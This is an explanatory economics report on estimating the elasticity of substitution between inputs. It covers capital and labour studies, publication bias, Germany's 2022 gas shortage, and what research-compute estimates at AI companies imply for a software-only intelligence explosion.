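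The best-known estimate above 1 also comes from comparing countries, but it compares their trends. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2013), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, used at least 15 years of data for each of 59 countries between 1975 and 2012. Rental rates are hard to observe, so they used the price of investment goods, such as machines and computers, relative to consumer goods. Labour's share of income fell more in countries where investment goods became cheaper faster. This pattern requires σ above 1, because cheaper capital raises capital's share only in that case. Their preferred estimate was about 1.25.

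A small difference in σ can reverse the effect of cheaper capital on labour's share of income. In a CES function, capital's cost share is proportional to r^(1−σ), where r is the rental price of capital relative to the price of output. The world price of investment goods fell by 25 percent over the period. If r fell by as much and capital started with 35 percent of costs, capital's share would rise to 37.6 percent at σ = 1.25, and labour's would fall by 2.6 percentage points. Karabarbounis and Neiman likewise attribute about half of the five-point fall in the global labour share to cheaper capital. At σ = 0.7, capital's share would drop to 32 percent and labour's would rise.

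They checked two other explanations for the pattern. Profits might have risen most where the price of investment goods fell most, which would depress labour's share even at σ = 1, but allowing for markups over cost barely changed the estimate. Capital might also have become more productive in the same countries. They calculate that this would have biased the estimate of σ upwards by less than 0.05 if it followed the pattern of overall productivity growth.

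Their method also assumes that each country moved from one long-run equilibrium to another, so that the rental rate follows the price of investment goods. Glover and Short (2019) instead followed economies along the path between equilibria. They estimated σ near or below 1 and concluded that capital accumulation cannot explain the decline in labour's share. The two studies disagree about what caused a worldwide trend because their estimates of σ lie on opposite sides of 1.

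### Publication bias

Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution from 121 published studies. Three-quarters lie between 0 and 1, and 21 percent are above 1. When every study has the same weight, the average is 0.9, close enough to 1 to make the Cobb-Douglas function look reasonable.

They argue that publication bias inflates this average. A negative σ makes no economic sense, so a researcher who gets one will suspect a mistake and try another specification. Noisy data produce estimates that are far too high as often as ones that are far too low, but a σ of 1.5 doesn't look like a mistake. If researchers discard the estimates that are too low and keep those that are too high, the published average is too high, and the least precise studies have the highest estimates.

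The data fit this account. Gechert and colleagues regressed each estimate on its standard error, a measure of its imprecision, and got

estimate = 0.49 + 0.88 × standard error

On the line relating elasticity estimates to their standard errors, estimates average 0.58 at a standard error of 0.1 and 0.93 at a standard error of 0.5. Extending the line to a standard error of zero gives about 0.5. There are also suspiciously few estimates just below the usual threshold for statistical significance, with 9 there and 30 just above it.

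Some methods may give both noisier and higher estimates, which would link precision to the size of the estimate even without publication bias. To allow for this, Gechert and colleagues predicted each standard error from the study's sample size, which should have little to do with the method. The corrected average then fell to 0.3. Other corrections gave between 0.4 and 0.55, and 0.5 is a fair summary.

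Their preferred estimate is 0.3, and the upper end of its 95 percent interval is 0.6. Besides correcting for publication bias, they gave more weight to studies that use what they consider the best methods, mainly those that compare industries instead of countries and that use the condition for capital. They acknowledge that other economists may define best practice differently. The evidence against σ = 1 does not depend on that choice, because correcting for publication bias alone lowers the average to 0.5.

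### Why the estimates differ

Firms need time to replace machines and redesign work, so σ is lower over short periods. Gechert and colleagues found that explicitly short-run estimates are about 0.4 lower than long-run ones, holding other features of the studies constant.

Estimates also disagree because the cost of capital is harder to measure than wages. Payroll records show wages, but most firms own their machines and pay no observable rent for them. Economists therefore have to construct the cost of capital, r, from interest rates, depreciation, taxes and equipment prices. Estimates of the elasticity that use the condition for capital average 0.5, while those that use the condition for labour average 1.1. The gap is still nearly 0.3 when other features of the studies are held constant.

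Errors in the price data could explain part of this gap. Random error in a price pulls the slope of a regression towards zero. This makes the estimate of σ too low when the slope is σ, and pulls it towards 1 when the slope is σ − 1, as in the spending version. A badly measured r could therefore make the capital-based estimates too low, including the 0.3 that Gechert and colleagues prefer. However, studies that use the conditions for capital and labour together get results close to the capital-based ones, which supports those estimates.

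Some choices that seem purely technical affect estimates of σ as much. Studies that express the CES function relative to a baseline point estimate σ to be about 0.3 lower than those that do not. Studies that replace the CES function with a simpler approximation get values about 0.2 higher, probably because the approximation starts from σ = 1 and is accurate only near it. Comparing industries instead of countries lowers σ by about 0.2, as expected if wages and efficiency rise together across countries.

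### The impossibility result of 1978

Better data would not remove the most basic difficulty. Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved in 1978 that a single history of output, inputs and marginal products cannot reveal σ, because technology also changes and may favour one input over the other. Economists call this biased technical change.

Let A_K and A_L measure how much work a unit of capital and a unit of labour do, compared with the baseline. The regression equation becomes

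ln(K/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/r) + (σ − 1)·ln(A_K/A_L)

Each year adds one observation of K/L and one of w/r, but also a new unknown in the last term. Suppose that over a decade labour becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to capital, and capital per worker rises by 5 percent. Every row of this table fits both changes exactly.

| Assumed σ | Change in capital's efficiency relative to labour's |
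|---|---|
| 0.3 | −3% |
| 0.5 | about 0 |
| 0.8 | +15% |
| 1.3 | −22% |

At σ = 0.8, for example, the price change alone would have raised capital per worker by 8 percent. If machines had also become 15 percent more efficient relative to workers, firms would have needed less capital, and capital per worker would have risen by only 5 percent. More years of data do not help, because each year adds another unknown value of A_K/A_L. Estimating σ therefore requires an assumption about technology or prices.

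The simplest assumption is that technical change favours neither input, so the last term is constant. Ernst Berndt assumed this in 1976 and estimated σ at about 1 for the United States. Others assume that the bias grows at a steady rate. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, report that two later studies of this kind estimated σ at 0.5 to 0.9. A steady bias adds a straight-line trend to the regression, so only price movements around their own trend help identify σ. Those movements are often brief, and firms may not have had time to respond fully. Miguel León-Ledesma and colleagues showed in 2010 that the correct σ is hard to recover even when the bias does grow steadily.

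The other solution is to find price differences unrelated to technology. Karabarbounis and Neiman used changes in the price of investment goods, assuming that capital's efficiency did not grow faster where those goods became cheaper. Oberfield and Raval used differences in local wages. A sudden loss of supply can also create such price differences, as when Germany lost its Russian gas in 2022.

### Building up from factories

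Oberfield and Raval used the US Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants every five years. They assumed that in a given year plants across the country pay the same price for capital, but wages depend on the local labour market. They regressed each plant's ratio of capital to labour spending on the local wage, after adjusting wages for workers' education and experience. Places with high wages in 1990 mostly still had them in 2000, so plants had years to adjust, and the slope gives a long-run σ, which they estimated at between 0.3 and 0.5.

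Local wages could still be high because local plants use better technology. To rule this out, they looked for causes of wage differences that have no direct connection with manufacturing methods. One is climate, since people accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant. Another is growth in other local industries, which raises the pay a factory must offer. Using only wage differences from these sources, they still estimated σ at between about 0.3 and 0.6.

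They also followed the same plants over time. The response of a plant's capital–labour ratio to wages implied a σ of 0.21 within a five-year census interval and 0.34 in the long run. Both estimates are lower than those from comparing plants in different places, because they leave out new plants that open with a different mix of capital and labour and old plants that close.

The elasticity of substitution (σ) is higher for manufacturing as a whole than for a single plant because customers can switch between plants. For example, suppose two plants have the same total costs and each uses capital and labour in fixed proportions. One spends 20 percent of its costs on capital and the other 80 percent. If wages rise by 10 percent, the first plant's costs rise by 8 percent and the second's by 2 percent. If both raise their prices to match, and customers buy 3 percent less for each 1 percent increase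 in price, output falls by 21 percent at the first plant and 6 percent at the second. Capital per worker across the two plants rises by nearly 11 percent, so their combined σ is about 1.1, although neither plant has changed its mix.

Oberfield and Raval express this as a weighted average:

aggregate σ = (1 − χ)·(plant σ) + χ·ε

Here ε is the percentage by which a plant's sales fall when its price rises by one percent. The weight χ measures how much plants differ in their capital shares, from 0 if they are all alike to 1 if every plant uses only one input. In the two-plant example χ is 0.36, and 0.36 × 3 is 1.08.

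Plants within American industries are much more alike, with χ averaging 0.1 in 1987 and below 0.2 in every industry. The average plant σ was 0.43, and ε was effectively 2.9 once Oberfield and Raval allowed for purchased materials. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9, or 0.68, the industry average they report. Including shifts between industries gives 0.72 for all manufacturing. That figure had fallen to 0.54 by 2007, partly because customers had become less willing to switch between plants.

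If every American plant had used capital and labour in fixed proportions, the same formula would give a σ of about 0.3 within industries. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that if the efficiencies of such plants follow a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of exceptionally efficient plants, the economy as a whole behaves exactly as a Cobb-Douglas function with σ = 1. David Levhari showed in 1968 that other distributions give other elasticities. At the American value of ε, fixed-proportions plants would produce a σ of 1 only if χ were 0.34, more than three times the average in the data.

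In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) apply Houthakker's and Levhari's idea to AI and jobs. In their model, a firm produces output through a fixed sequence of steps, some done by people and others by AI under human supervision. Each firm needs manual labour, capital and what they call AI management labour, the work of checking AI's output, in fixed proportions. Firms differ in how well they can use AI. When checking becomes cheaper relative to manual work, more firms find AI worthwhile, and the economy uses more checking and less manual labour. Total output and inputs across the economy follow a CES function with σ below 1.

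The result needs strong assumptions. Capital must be equally productive in every firm, all firms must organise work in the same way, and their success with AI must follow a particular distribution, which Demirer and colleagues derive so that the economy-wide function is CES. They can obtain any σ between 0 and 1 this way, so the model does not provide an estimate of σ. They also point out that many different arrangements of work inside firms would give the same economy-wide function, so national data cannot show how rigid an individual firm is.

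### Borrowing the figures for AI

Models of AI's economic effects depend heavily on σ, and there is little direct evidence of its value. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) simulates a fall in the price of AI in a Latin American economy. Formal employment grows if AI and workers are complements, while demand for formal workers weakens if they are substitutes. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), better AI raises wages unless the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour exceeds a threshold. Yango discounts that possibility because the threshold is well above "standard empirical estimates".

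These estimates have been applied most directly to AI in the debate about whether AI systems could rapidly improve AI without more chips. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ between research labour and computing power, so it pointed to the rest of the economy, where inputs are often complements. Its example was a σ of 0.7 for American manufacturing, from the 2014 version of Oberfield and Raval's *Micro Data and Macro Technology*. On that basis it argued that software-driven acceleration would stop before research became ten times as efficient.

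How strict the bottleneck looks depends on which estimate of the elasticity of substitution one uses. The table gives the limit, s^(1/ρ), when the fixed input accounts for half of spending. For AI research, this limit is how many times faster progress could become with unlimited research labour and no extra computing power.

| Estimate for capital and labour | σ | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Karabarbounis and Neiman | 1.25 | none |
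| Gechert and colleagues, uncorrected average | 0.9 | 512 |
| Oberfield and Raval, 2014 version | 0.7 | 5 |
| Oberfield and Raval, value for 2007 | 0.54 | 2.3 |
| Gechert and colleagues, corrected for publication bias | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gechert and colleagues, preferred figure | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Correcting for publication bias alone lowers the limit from 512 to 2. If evidence about factories applies to AI research at all, the more recent evidence supports a tighter bottleneck than Epoch AI's example did.

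Forethought argues that estimates from factories mostly do not apply to AI research. They measure the effect of more workers, while AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. Researchers can also run smaller experiments or stop unpromising ones early, which has no counterpart in a washing-machine factory. Forethought also considers a limit below 10 implausible, because there are many ways to use abundant research labour, and suggests a ρ between −0.2 and 0, or a σ above 0.83. This last argument depends on conversations with AI researchers and the author's judgement, and a sceptic could accept a low limit.

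Forethought also objects that most estimates are short-run. It cites economist Charles Jones's hypothesis that firms eventually invent methods suited to whichever input is plentiful, so that σ approaches 1 in the long run. Oberfield and Raval's model partly supports this. If σ is below 1 with technology fixed, it rises when inventors can respond to prices, though never above 1. But at least 70 percent of the estimates that Gechert and colleagues collected were meant to be long-run, so a short time horizon does not explain the corrected average of 0.5.

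There is even less reason to apply capital-labour estimates to the inputs to a training run, where σ ranges from about 0.4 or less between chips and power to as much as 1 between chips and time. These values depend on how circuits and training algorithms combine chips, power, time and text, so regressions on machines and workers could not have predicted them.

The manufacturing figure also includes the effect of customers moving between plants and industries, which has no equivalent in a single training run. In 1987, these moves accounted for 42 percent of substitution in American manufacturing, and changes inside plants accounted for the other 58 percent. A developer short of power cannot get the same model by shifting work to a plant that uses less power, unless it owns one. The plant-level σ of 0.3 to 0.5 is a closer comparison, but it describes how factories replace workers with machines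 over many years.

Rationing distorts both the regression and cost shares, because a developer waiting for chips or a grid connection has not chosen its mix of inputs by price.

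## Energy shortages as a test: Germany without Russian gas

In 2022 the elasticity of substitution σ became a national political issue in Germany. The country bought about 55 percent of its natural gas from Russia before the invasion of Ukraine in February, and its government then had to decide whether to stop. Forecasts of the cost ranged from 0.2 percent of GDP to more than 12 percent, largely because forecasters disagreed about how well the economy could replace gas. Russia then cut the supply itself, in steps between June and the end of August, which tested the forecasts.

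### What the forecasters assumed

Industry leaders argued as if production needed its inputs in fixed proportions. Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, asked in March whether Germans wanted to destroy their entire economy. The argument was that less gas would mean less glass, then fewer bottles, then a shortage of medicines. If every link in the chain needs its inputs in fixed ratios, 20 percent less gas cuts output by 20 percent all along the chain. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023), a retrospective on the debate, lists the highest estimates of the loss as 12.7 percent of GDP, from a study paid for by a business association, and 6 percent, from a union-financed institute.

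Tom Krebs (2022), in *Economic Consequences of a Sudden Stop of Energy Imports*, assumed a shortfall of 32 percent of German gas use. After savings by households and power stations, industry would have 53 percent less gas. He treated production in six gas-intensive sectors, including chemicals, metals and glass, as close to fixed proportions, so their lost output would directly reduce GDP by 1.6 percent. He multiplied this by 2 to 5 to allow for customers who could not get materials, which gave a loss of 3.2 to 8 percent. Falling demand could add another 2 to 4 points, for a total of up to 12 percent. Fixed proportions across the whole economy would imply a far larger loss of 32 percent.

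Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) had published a much lower forecast, *What if?*, on 7 March. They assumed that other suppliers could replace only 5 points of the 55 percent of Germany's gas that came from Russia. Burning coal instead of gas in power stations would free almost 20 more points, leaving a shortfall of 30 percent. They put this into a model of forty countries and thirty sectors, with nested CES functions linking the sectors, and found a loss of 0.2 to 0.3 percent of national spending.

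Because σ is uncertain, Bachmann and colleagues also tried a simpler model, a single CES function of gas and everything else. With σ at 0.1, below most published estimates, and gas at 1 percent of spending, the loss was 2.2 percent of GDP. Their headline range was 0.5 to 3 percent, with the top rounded up to allow for effects that the models left out, such as a fall in consumer spending. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that "don't really work", and Germany kept buying Russian gas.

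### Why a small elasticity can be enough

Gas's small cost share explains most of the gap between the forecasts. With gas at 1 percent of spending, x the amount of gas relative to normal, and all other inputs unchanged, output is

y = (0.01·x^ρ + 0.99)^(1/ρ)

At σ = 0.05, ρ is −19. If gas falls by 20 percent, x^ρ is 0.8^(−19), or about 69, so the gas term rises from 0.01 to 0.69. The sum is 1.68, and raising it to the power −1/19 gives 0.973. Output falls by 2.7 percent, compared with 20 percent at σ = 0.

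Gas becomes the bottleneck only when its term in the CES function is about as large as the 0.99 term for everything else. At σ = 0.05 the two terms are equal after a gas cut of about 21 percent, and beyond that output falls almost as fast as gas. The output loss therefore depends as much on the size of the cut as on σ.

| σ | Output loss, 20% less gas | Output loss, 30% less gas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% |
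| 0.04 | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Moll and colleagues use the 20 percent cut to argue that an economy with a very low σ behaves very differently from one with σ = 0. In *The “Baqaee-Farhi Approach” and a Russian Gas Embargo* (2023), the critic François Geerolf instead uses the 30 percent cut that the original forecast assumed. He calculates that it would reduce GDP by 11 percent at σ = 0.05 and 15 percent at σ = 0.04, several times the top of the published range. He concludes that an economy with a little substitution can behave much like one with none. With this formula, the loss stays within the published upper bound of 3 percent only if σ is at least 0.09. In the survey of gas-demand studies that the forecasters had cited, the median short-run elasticity was 0.12, but a quarter of the estimates were 0.05 or lower.

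Geerolf's second objection is about prices. In a CES function with σ = 0.1, a 30 percent cut in gas makes it 35 times as expensive relative to other inputs. He finds it implausible that GDP would fall by only 2.3 percent at such a price. He thinks factories would shut down and stop using labour and machines as well as gas, whereas the function assumes that all other inputs stay in use. He also doubts that σ is constant. A chemical plant can replace gas as a source of heat but not as a raw material, so substitution may get harder as the easy savings run out.

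### What happened

The cutoff removed Russian gas equal to 41 percent of Germany's previous consumption. Extra imports, mainly from Norway and sellers of liquefied gas, replaced most of it, and consumption fell by 20 percent between July 2022 and March 2023. The table compares the actual savings with a path that several of the original forecasters sketched in August 2022.

| User | Expected cut in gas use | Actual cut |
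|---|---|---|
| Industry | 26% | 26% |
| Households and small businesses | 16% | 17% |
| Power stations | 45% | 2% |
| Total | 25% | 20% |

Power stations saved almost nothing because drought had reduced hydropower, French reactors were down for maintenance, and Germany had closed three of its own.

Industrial output fell less than gas use. Moll and colleagues report that production in energy-intensive industries, such as chemicals, metals and paper, fell by close to 20 percent, while output in the rest of industry fell only slightly. Energy-intensive industries make up about a sixth of German industrial production. Their customers replaced lost domestic supply with imports, and net imports of plastics, aluminium and tyres rose. BASF cut ammonia production at its main site and brought in ammonia from its plants elsewhere, including those in the United States.

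German GDP grew by 1.9 percent in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated. The forecasts described losses relative to an economy with Russian gas, which nobody can observe. A 12 percent loss fits these figures only if Germany would otherwise have grown by about 12 percent. The figures rule out the largest forecasts but are consistent with a loss of either 0.3 percent or 2 percent.

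Spending on gas gives a rough estimate of σ. It rose from about 1 percent of national spending to about 4 percent while gas consumption fell by a fifth, so the relative price rose about fivefold. Together, these changes imply a σ of about 0.14, for which the formula gives an output loss of about half a percent. The true σ may be higher, because the 4 percent is a peak and many users had contracts that shielded them from the market price. Some people also saved gas out of solidarity with Ukraine, which would make σ lower.

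Production within the gas-intensive industries may have been much more rigid. Their output fell by almost 20 percent, while industry as a whole used 26 percent less gas. If the gas-intensive industries cut their gas use by about the same proportion as industry as a whole, they behaved almost as fixed proportions imply. The sector figures were not yet out, but Moll and colleagues expected them to show that gas use fell by more than output. In either case, most of the flexibility came from changing what Germany produced and what it imported.

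### Luck, outside help and lasting damage

Two of the retrospective's three authors had been on the original team, so they were judging their own forecast, but they examined the main alternative explanations. Mild weather accounts for about 18 of the 142 terawatt-hours of gas that Germany saved in 2022, or 13 percent. They also calculate that Germany could have coped with a stop to Russian deliveries in April, which sceptics had thought impossible. The country imported about 100 terawatt-hours of Russian gas between April and August, less than the 160 it had in storage at the end of the winter.

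New supply is a stronger objection, because buying more gas is not substitution. The economist James Hamilton, in a comment published with Moll and colleagues' paper, says the most important reason for the mild outcome is that Germany did not have to adjust alone. Its pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic metres a month, but it also passed less gas on to its neighbours, so the net loss was about 2 billion. The European Union as a whole used 18 percent less gas, and Europe outbid other buyers for liquefied gas at very high prices. The actual shortage was smaller than the 30 percent in the March forecast. It was also smaller than the 27 percent in a milder scenario that Krebs had considered, in which the supply-side loss was 1.2 to 3 percent of GDP, so the outcome does not refute that scenario.

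Germany designed its subsidies to preserve the incentive to save gas. Each household received a credit based on 80 percent of its past consumption and still paid the full market price for every extra unit. Households and small businesses accounted for 37 percent of the gas that Germany saved. Much of that saving came from people living in colder rooms, a loss that GDP does not include. Real wages also fell more in 2022 than in any year since 1950, partly because imports cost more.

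Hamilton adds that the CES calculation assumes all workers and machines stay employed, which rules out a recession. He agrees that the effect was small in this case, but earlier oil shocks did idle car factories. Krebs had warned that manufacturers might go bankrupt or move abroad, causing lasting damage. The retrospective covers only the first year, and energy-intensive production was still far below its earlier level when that year ended. Importing ammonia protects its buyers, but if the German plant never reopens, its production remains lost after the shortage ends.

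### The American record since the oil shocks

Longer records show much more flexibility than a single winter can, but from one year to the next the American economy uses energy in almost fixed proportion to its other inputs. *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) fits a CES function of energy and a combined capital-labour input to data for the whole United States. It finds a very low short-run elasticity, which an earlier version of the paper calls "near Leontief".

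With σ that low, the data also show how efficiently the economy uses energy each year. This efficiency began to rise quickly when oil prices jumped in the 1970s. *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (2012), by the same economists, found that progress in saving energy and progress in saving capital and labour tended to move in opposite directions over the medium run. This suggests that inventors have limited time and use it to save whichever input has become expensive.

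If the ratio of energy to other inputs is fixed, a higher energy price raises energy's cost share, which makes energy-saving inventions more profitable. As these spread, each unit of output needs less energy and the share falls back. Over decades the economy behaves as if σ were far higher than it is in any single year. The yearly σ need not change, because the technology moves to a new fixed ratio. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler and colleagues, 2021) presents a global model that produces fairly stable cost shares in the long run, as σ = 1 would.

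### Installed equipment and new equipment

Energy use can also become more flexible without any invention. A glass manufacturer planning a furnace can pay more for a design that uses less gas. Once it has built the furnace, the gas needed per tonne of glass barely changes. Economists call such equipment putty-clay, because its design can be shaped like putty before it is built and is fixed like hardened clay afterwards. Moll and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe that uses this idea to explain why the elasticity rises with time.

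Suppose furnaces last twenty years and the industry replaces a twentieth of them each year. If the price of gas doubles permanently and σ is 1 at the design stage, every new furnace uses half as much gas as the old ones.

| Years after the price rise | Furnaces replaced | Fall in gas use | Measured σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.04 |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | 0.15 |
| 20 | 100% | 50% | 1 |

A study covering one year would find almost fixed proportions and one covering twenty years would find Cobb-Douglas, and both would be correct. Converting existing equipment can speed up substitution, as when one German firm switched its melting furnaces from gas to fuel oil.

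### A shortage of three or four years

AI developers facing input shortages by 2030 would have more time to adjust than Germany had in one winter, but less than the decades in the American case. Even Krebs, who expected great damage from a sudden stop, thought that phasing out Russian gas over three years would be costly but most likely manageable. Unlike most German firms, developers also know which inputs are likely to run short.

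Chips turn over much faster than furnaces. If the computing power of newly made AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips made over the next four years will supply 97 percent of all the AI computing power manufactured up to that point. Developers will be constrained by the designs that chipmakers offer and hardly at all by the chips they have already installed. Redirected research is less likely to help in time, since the energy savings that followed the oil shocks built up over decades. Power stations and transmission lines also last for decades, and they are slow to build, which limits supply.

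The German economy coped with the gas shortage mainly by importing finished products. An AI developer can do the equivalent by training its model in a country with spare power, but not if the power shortage is worldwide.

Power makes up about 17 percent of an AI developer's combined spending on chips and power, compared with 1 percent for gas in Germany. With that share and σ = 0.05, a 20 percent shortage would reduce output by 12.5 percent instead of 2.7 percent. The shortage could also be much larger, because under the middle estimates for 2030, a developer would have enough power for less than a quarter of the computing its chips could do.

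## Researchers and computing power at four AI companies

A developer short of chips or power can also look for better algorithms, which let it train an equally good model with fewer FLOP. Finding them takes researchers and chips for experiments. A production function for the speed of algorithmic progress therefore has two inputs, research labour and research compute (the FLOP a company uses for experiments). The elasticity of substitution σ between them determines how much a company with a fixed stock of chips gains from more researchers. Forecasters argue about σ because the extra researchers may soon be AI systems.

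### Why it matters whether σ is below 1

Whitfill and Wu start from an equation for algorithmic progress:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of a company's algorithms, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. F is a CES function of research compute K and research labour L. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for people duplicating each other's work, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ sets how past progress affects new progress. At φ = 1, the same research effort improves the algorithms by the same percentage every year. Below 1, that percentage shrinks as the algorithms improve, so ideas get harder to find. Above 1, the percentage grows and ideas get easier to find.

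They then suppose that an AI system can do all the work of a human researcher. With better algorithms, the system needs less computing power, so the company can run more copies of it on the same chips. Those copies then find still better algorithms, which allow more copies. If the percentage growth of A keeps rising while the stock of chips stays fixed, there is a software-only intelligence explosion. Whether that can happen depends on σ.

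| σ between researchers and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| below 1 | φ > 1 |
| exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

γ is the weight on compute in F. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, θ·A^(φ−1)·F^λ. If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts an upper limit on F, so the growth rate can keep rising only if A^(φ−1) does, which requires φ above 1. If σ is above 1, F eventually grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. With φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5, for example, the sums are 0.5 for σ below 1, 0.85 for σ = 1, and 1.2 for σ above 1, so an explosion happens only when σ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 implausible, because progress would accelerate without limit even with a constant team of human researchers.

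### The records of four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ with the regression that economists use for capital and labour, replacing capital with research compute. Their data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese company DeepSeek. The regressions use 27 company-year observations, although the years listed in the paper add up to 25.

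Headcounts come from PitchBook, a company database that does not separate researchers from other staff. Wages are calculated by dividing the staff costs in DeepMind's accounts for 2014–2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–2018 by headcount. Missing wages are estimated from job adverts, news reports and salary websites, assuming that salary makes up 40 percent of total pay. The price of compute is the rental rate of the chips each company probably used, divided by the FLOP those chips perform in an hour.

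Research compute is the least reliable of the four variables because the companies do not publish it. Whitfill and Wu added up Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for each company's models in each year. They used a third of each total as their estimate of research compute, because the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

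The regression gave σ = 2.58. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company with that σ uses six times as much compute per employee and spends three times as much on compute for each dollar of wages.

The FLOP in this regression may be the wrong measure of what researchers need. An experiment that reveals something about the largest models may have to be nearly as large as they are, and the largest models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments,

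E = x · (research compute / training compute)

where x allows for learning from smaller experiments. If a run a thousandth the size of the largest model is good enough, x is 1,000. An experiment's price is the price of a FLOP times the size of the largest training run. That price has risen even as FLOP became cheaper. In the regression, this change adds the logarithm of training compute as a control variable, and σ comes out at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means fixed proportions.

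The table gives both estimates of σ for each variant that Whitfill and Wu tried, with standard errors in brackets.

| Variant | Observations | Input: FLOP | Input: experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
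| Adjusted compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The standard errors understate the uncertainty in the estimates. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them by simulation instead, those for the main estimates roughly doubled, to 0.66 and 0.42. From 2020 onwards, when most of the growth in AI took place, the FLOP estimate is less than one standard error above 1.

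### One third of training compute

Because research compute is a third of training compute in every year and at every company, E is always x/3. The experiments regression therefore estimates how easily researchers can replace an input whose quantity never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu warn in a footnote that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio of research to training compute has changed.

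The assumption also puts the control variable inside the outcome. The outcome is the logarithm of research compute per employee, which equals

ln(training compute) − ln 3 − ln(headcount)

Once the regression holds training compute constant, it can explain only headcount. The estimate of −0.10 then means that, for training runs of a given size, companies had slightly more staff when wages were high relative to the price of compute. This is weak evidence for a claim about experiments. Any error in the estimates of training compute also appears in both the outcome and the control, so adding the control would change σ even if the FLOP version were right. This undermines Whitfill and Wu's reason for doubting that version, which is that σ should stay the same if it is right.

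The theory implies that the coefficient on training compute should be 1 − σ, but the regression leaves it free. Imposing this restriction changes the estimate of σ. If the number of experiments is constant, σ equals the log growth of headcount divided by the log growth of the cost of a frontier run relative to wages. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year and FLOP become 1.35 times cheaper, a run costs about three times as much each year. With constant wages, σ is then about 0.63 if headcount doubles each year and 1 if it triples. Headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. This rough calculation still assumes a constant number of experiments, but it shows that the result of near-perfect complementarity depends heavily on leaving the coefficient free.

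The true ratio of research to training compute may be far from a third. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, cites an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. That ratio is nine to one, 27 times the assumed figure. The two sources probably define research and training compute differently.

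If the ratio had been nine to one in every year, σ would stay the same, because the regressions allow for constant differences. But if it had risen 27-fold over ten years in which compute became 20 times cheaper relative to wages, the FLOP estimate would increase from 2.58 to about 3.7. The number of near-frontier experiments would also have risen 27-fold instead of staying constant.

### Prices, trends and the instrument

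The σ estimates of 0.89 and 2.58 fall on opposite sides of 1, although Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every test. By their own criterion, an explosion is possible at σ = 0.89 only if φ is above 1. In practice, a σ this close to 1 hardly restricts progress, since with equal cost shares unlimited research labour could speed it up about 300-fold.

Whitfill and Wu say only that they changed how they calculate compute prices. Counting better algorithms as a further fall in the price of compute, since each FLOP then does more work, is one change that would have this effect. Suppose that each year the price of compute halves relative to wages, and companies use six times as much compute per employee. That gives σ = 2.58. If algorithms also become four times as efficient each year, the relative price of useful compute falls to an eighth, and the same sixfold increase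 implies a σ of only 0.86.

But if each FLOP does four times as much work, the company also has four times as much useful compute. Its useful compute per employee then grows 24-fold, and σ is 1.53. Adjusting both price and quantity for steadily improving algorithms moves the estimate towards 1 without crossing it, while adjusting only the price can push it below 1. If Whitfill and Wu adjusted only the price, the estimate of 0.89 is too low.

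The larger weakness of the FLOP estimate is that almost everything in the data rises or falls steadily over time. At σ = 1, halving the price would double compute per employee, so the other threefold increase would need a different cause. The obvious candidates are scaling laws, which from 2020 convinced companies that larger models would be better, and the money investors gave them to build those models. The regression attributes the effects of both to cheaper compute. Economists face the same problem with capital and labour when technical change favours one of them.

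Whitfill and Wu tried to isolate the effect of prices by using the local wage for skilled workers as an instrument, a variable that should affect compute per employee only through the price ratio. It predicts the price ratio well in the FLOP version, with a first-stage F-statistic of 125, but the F-statistic in the experiments version is 9.9, just under the usual minimum of 10. The instrument does not remove the problem of trends. The regressions already allow for constant differences between companies, which removes the gap between wages in London and San Francisco and leaves mostly the gradual rise in local wages.

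Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that most of the variation comes from companies scaling up their training. They also list as limitations the small number of companies, the unreliable data, the CES form itself and the assumption that all research labour is of equal quality.

### The sixfold limit

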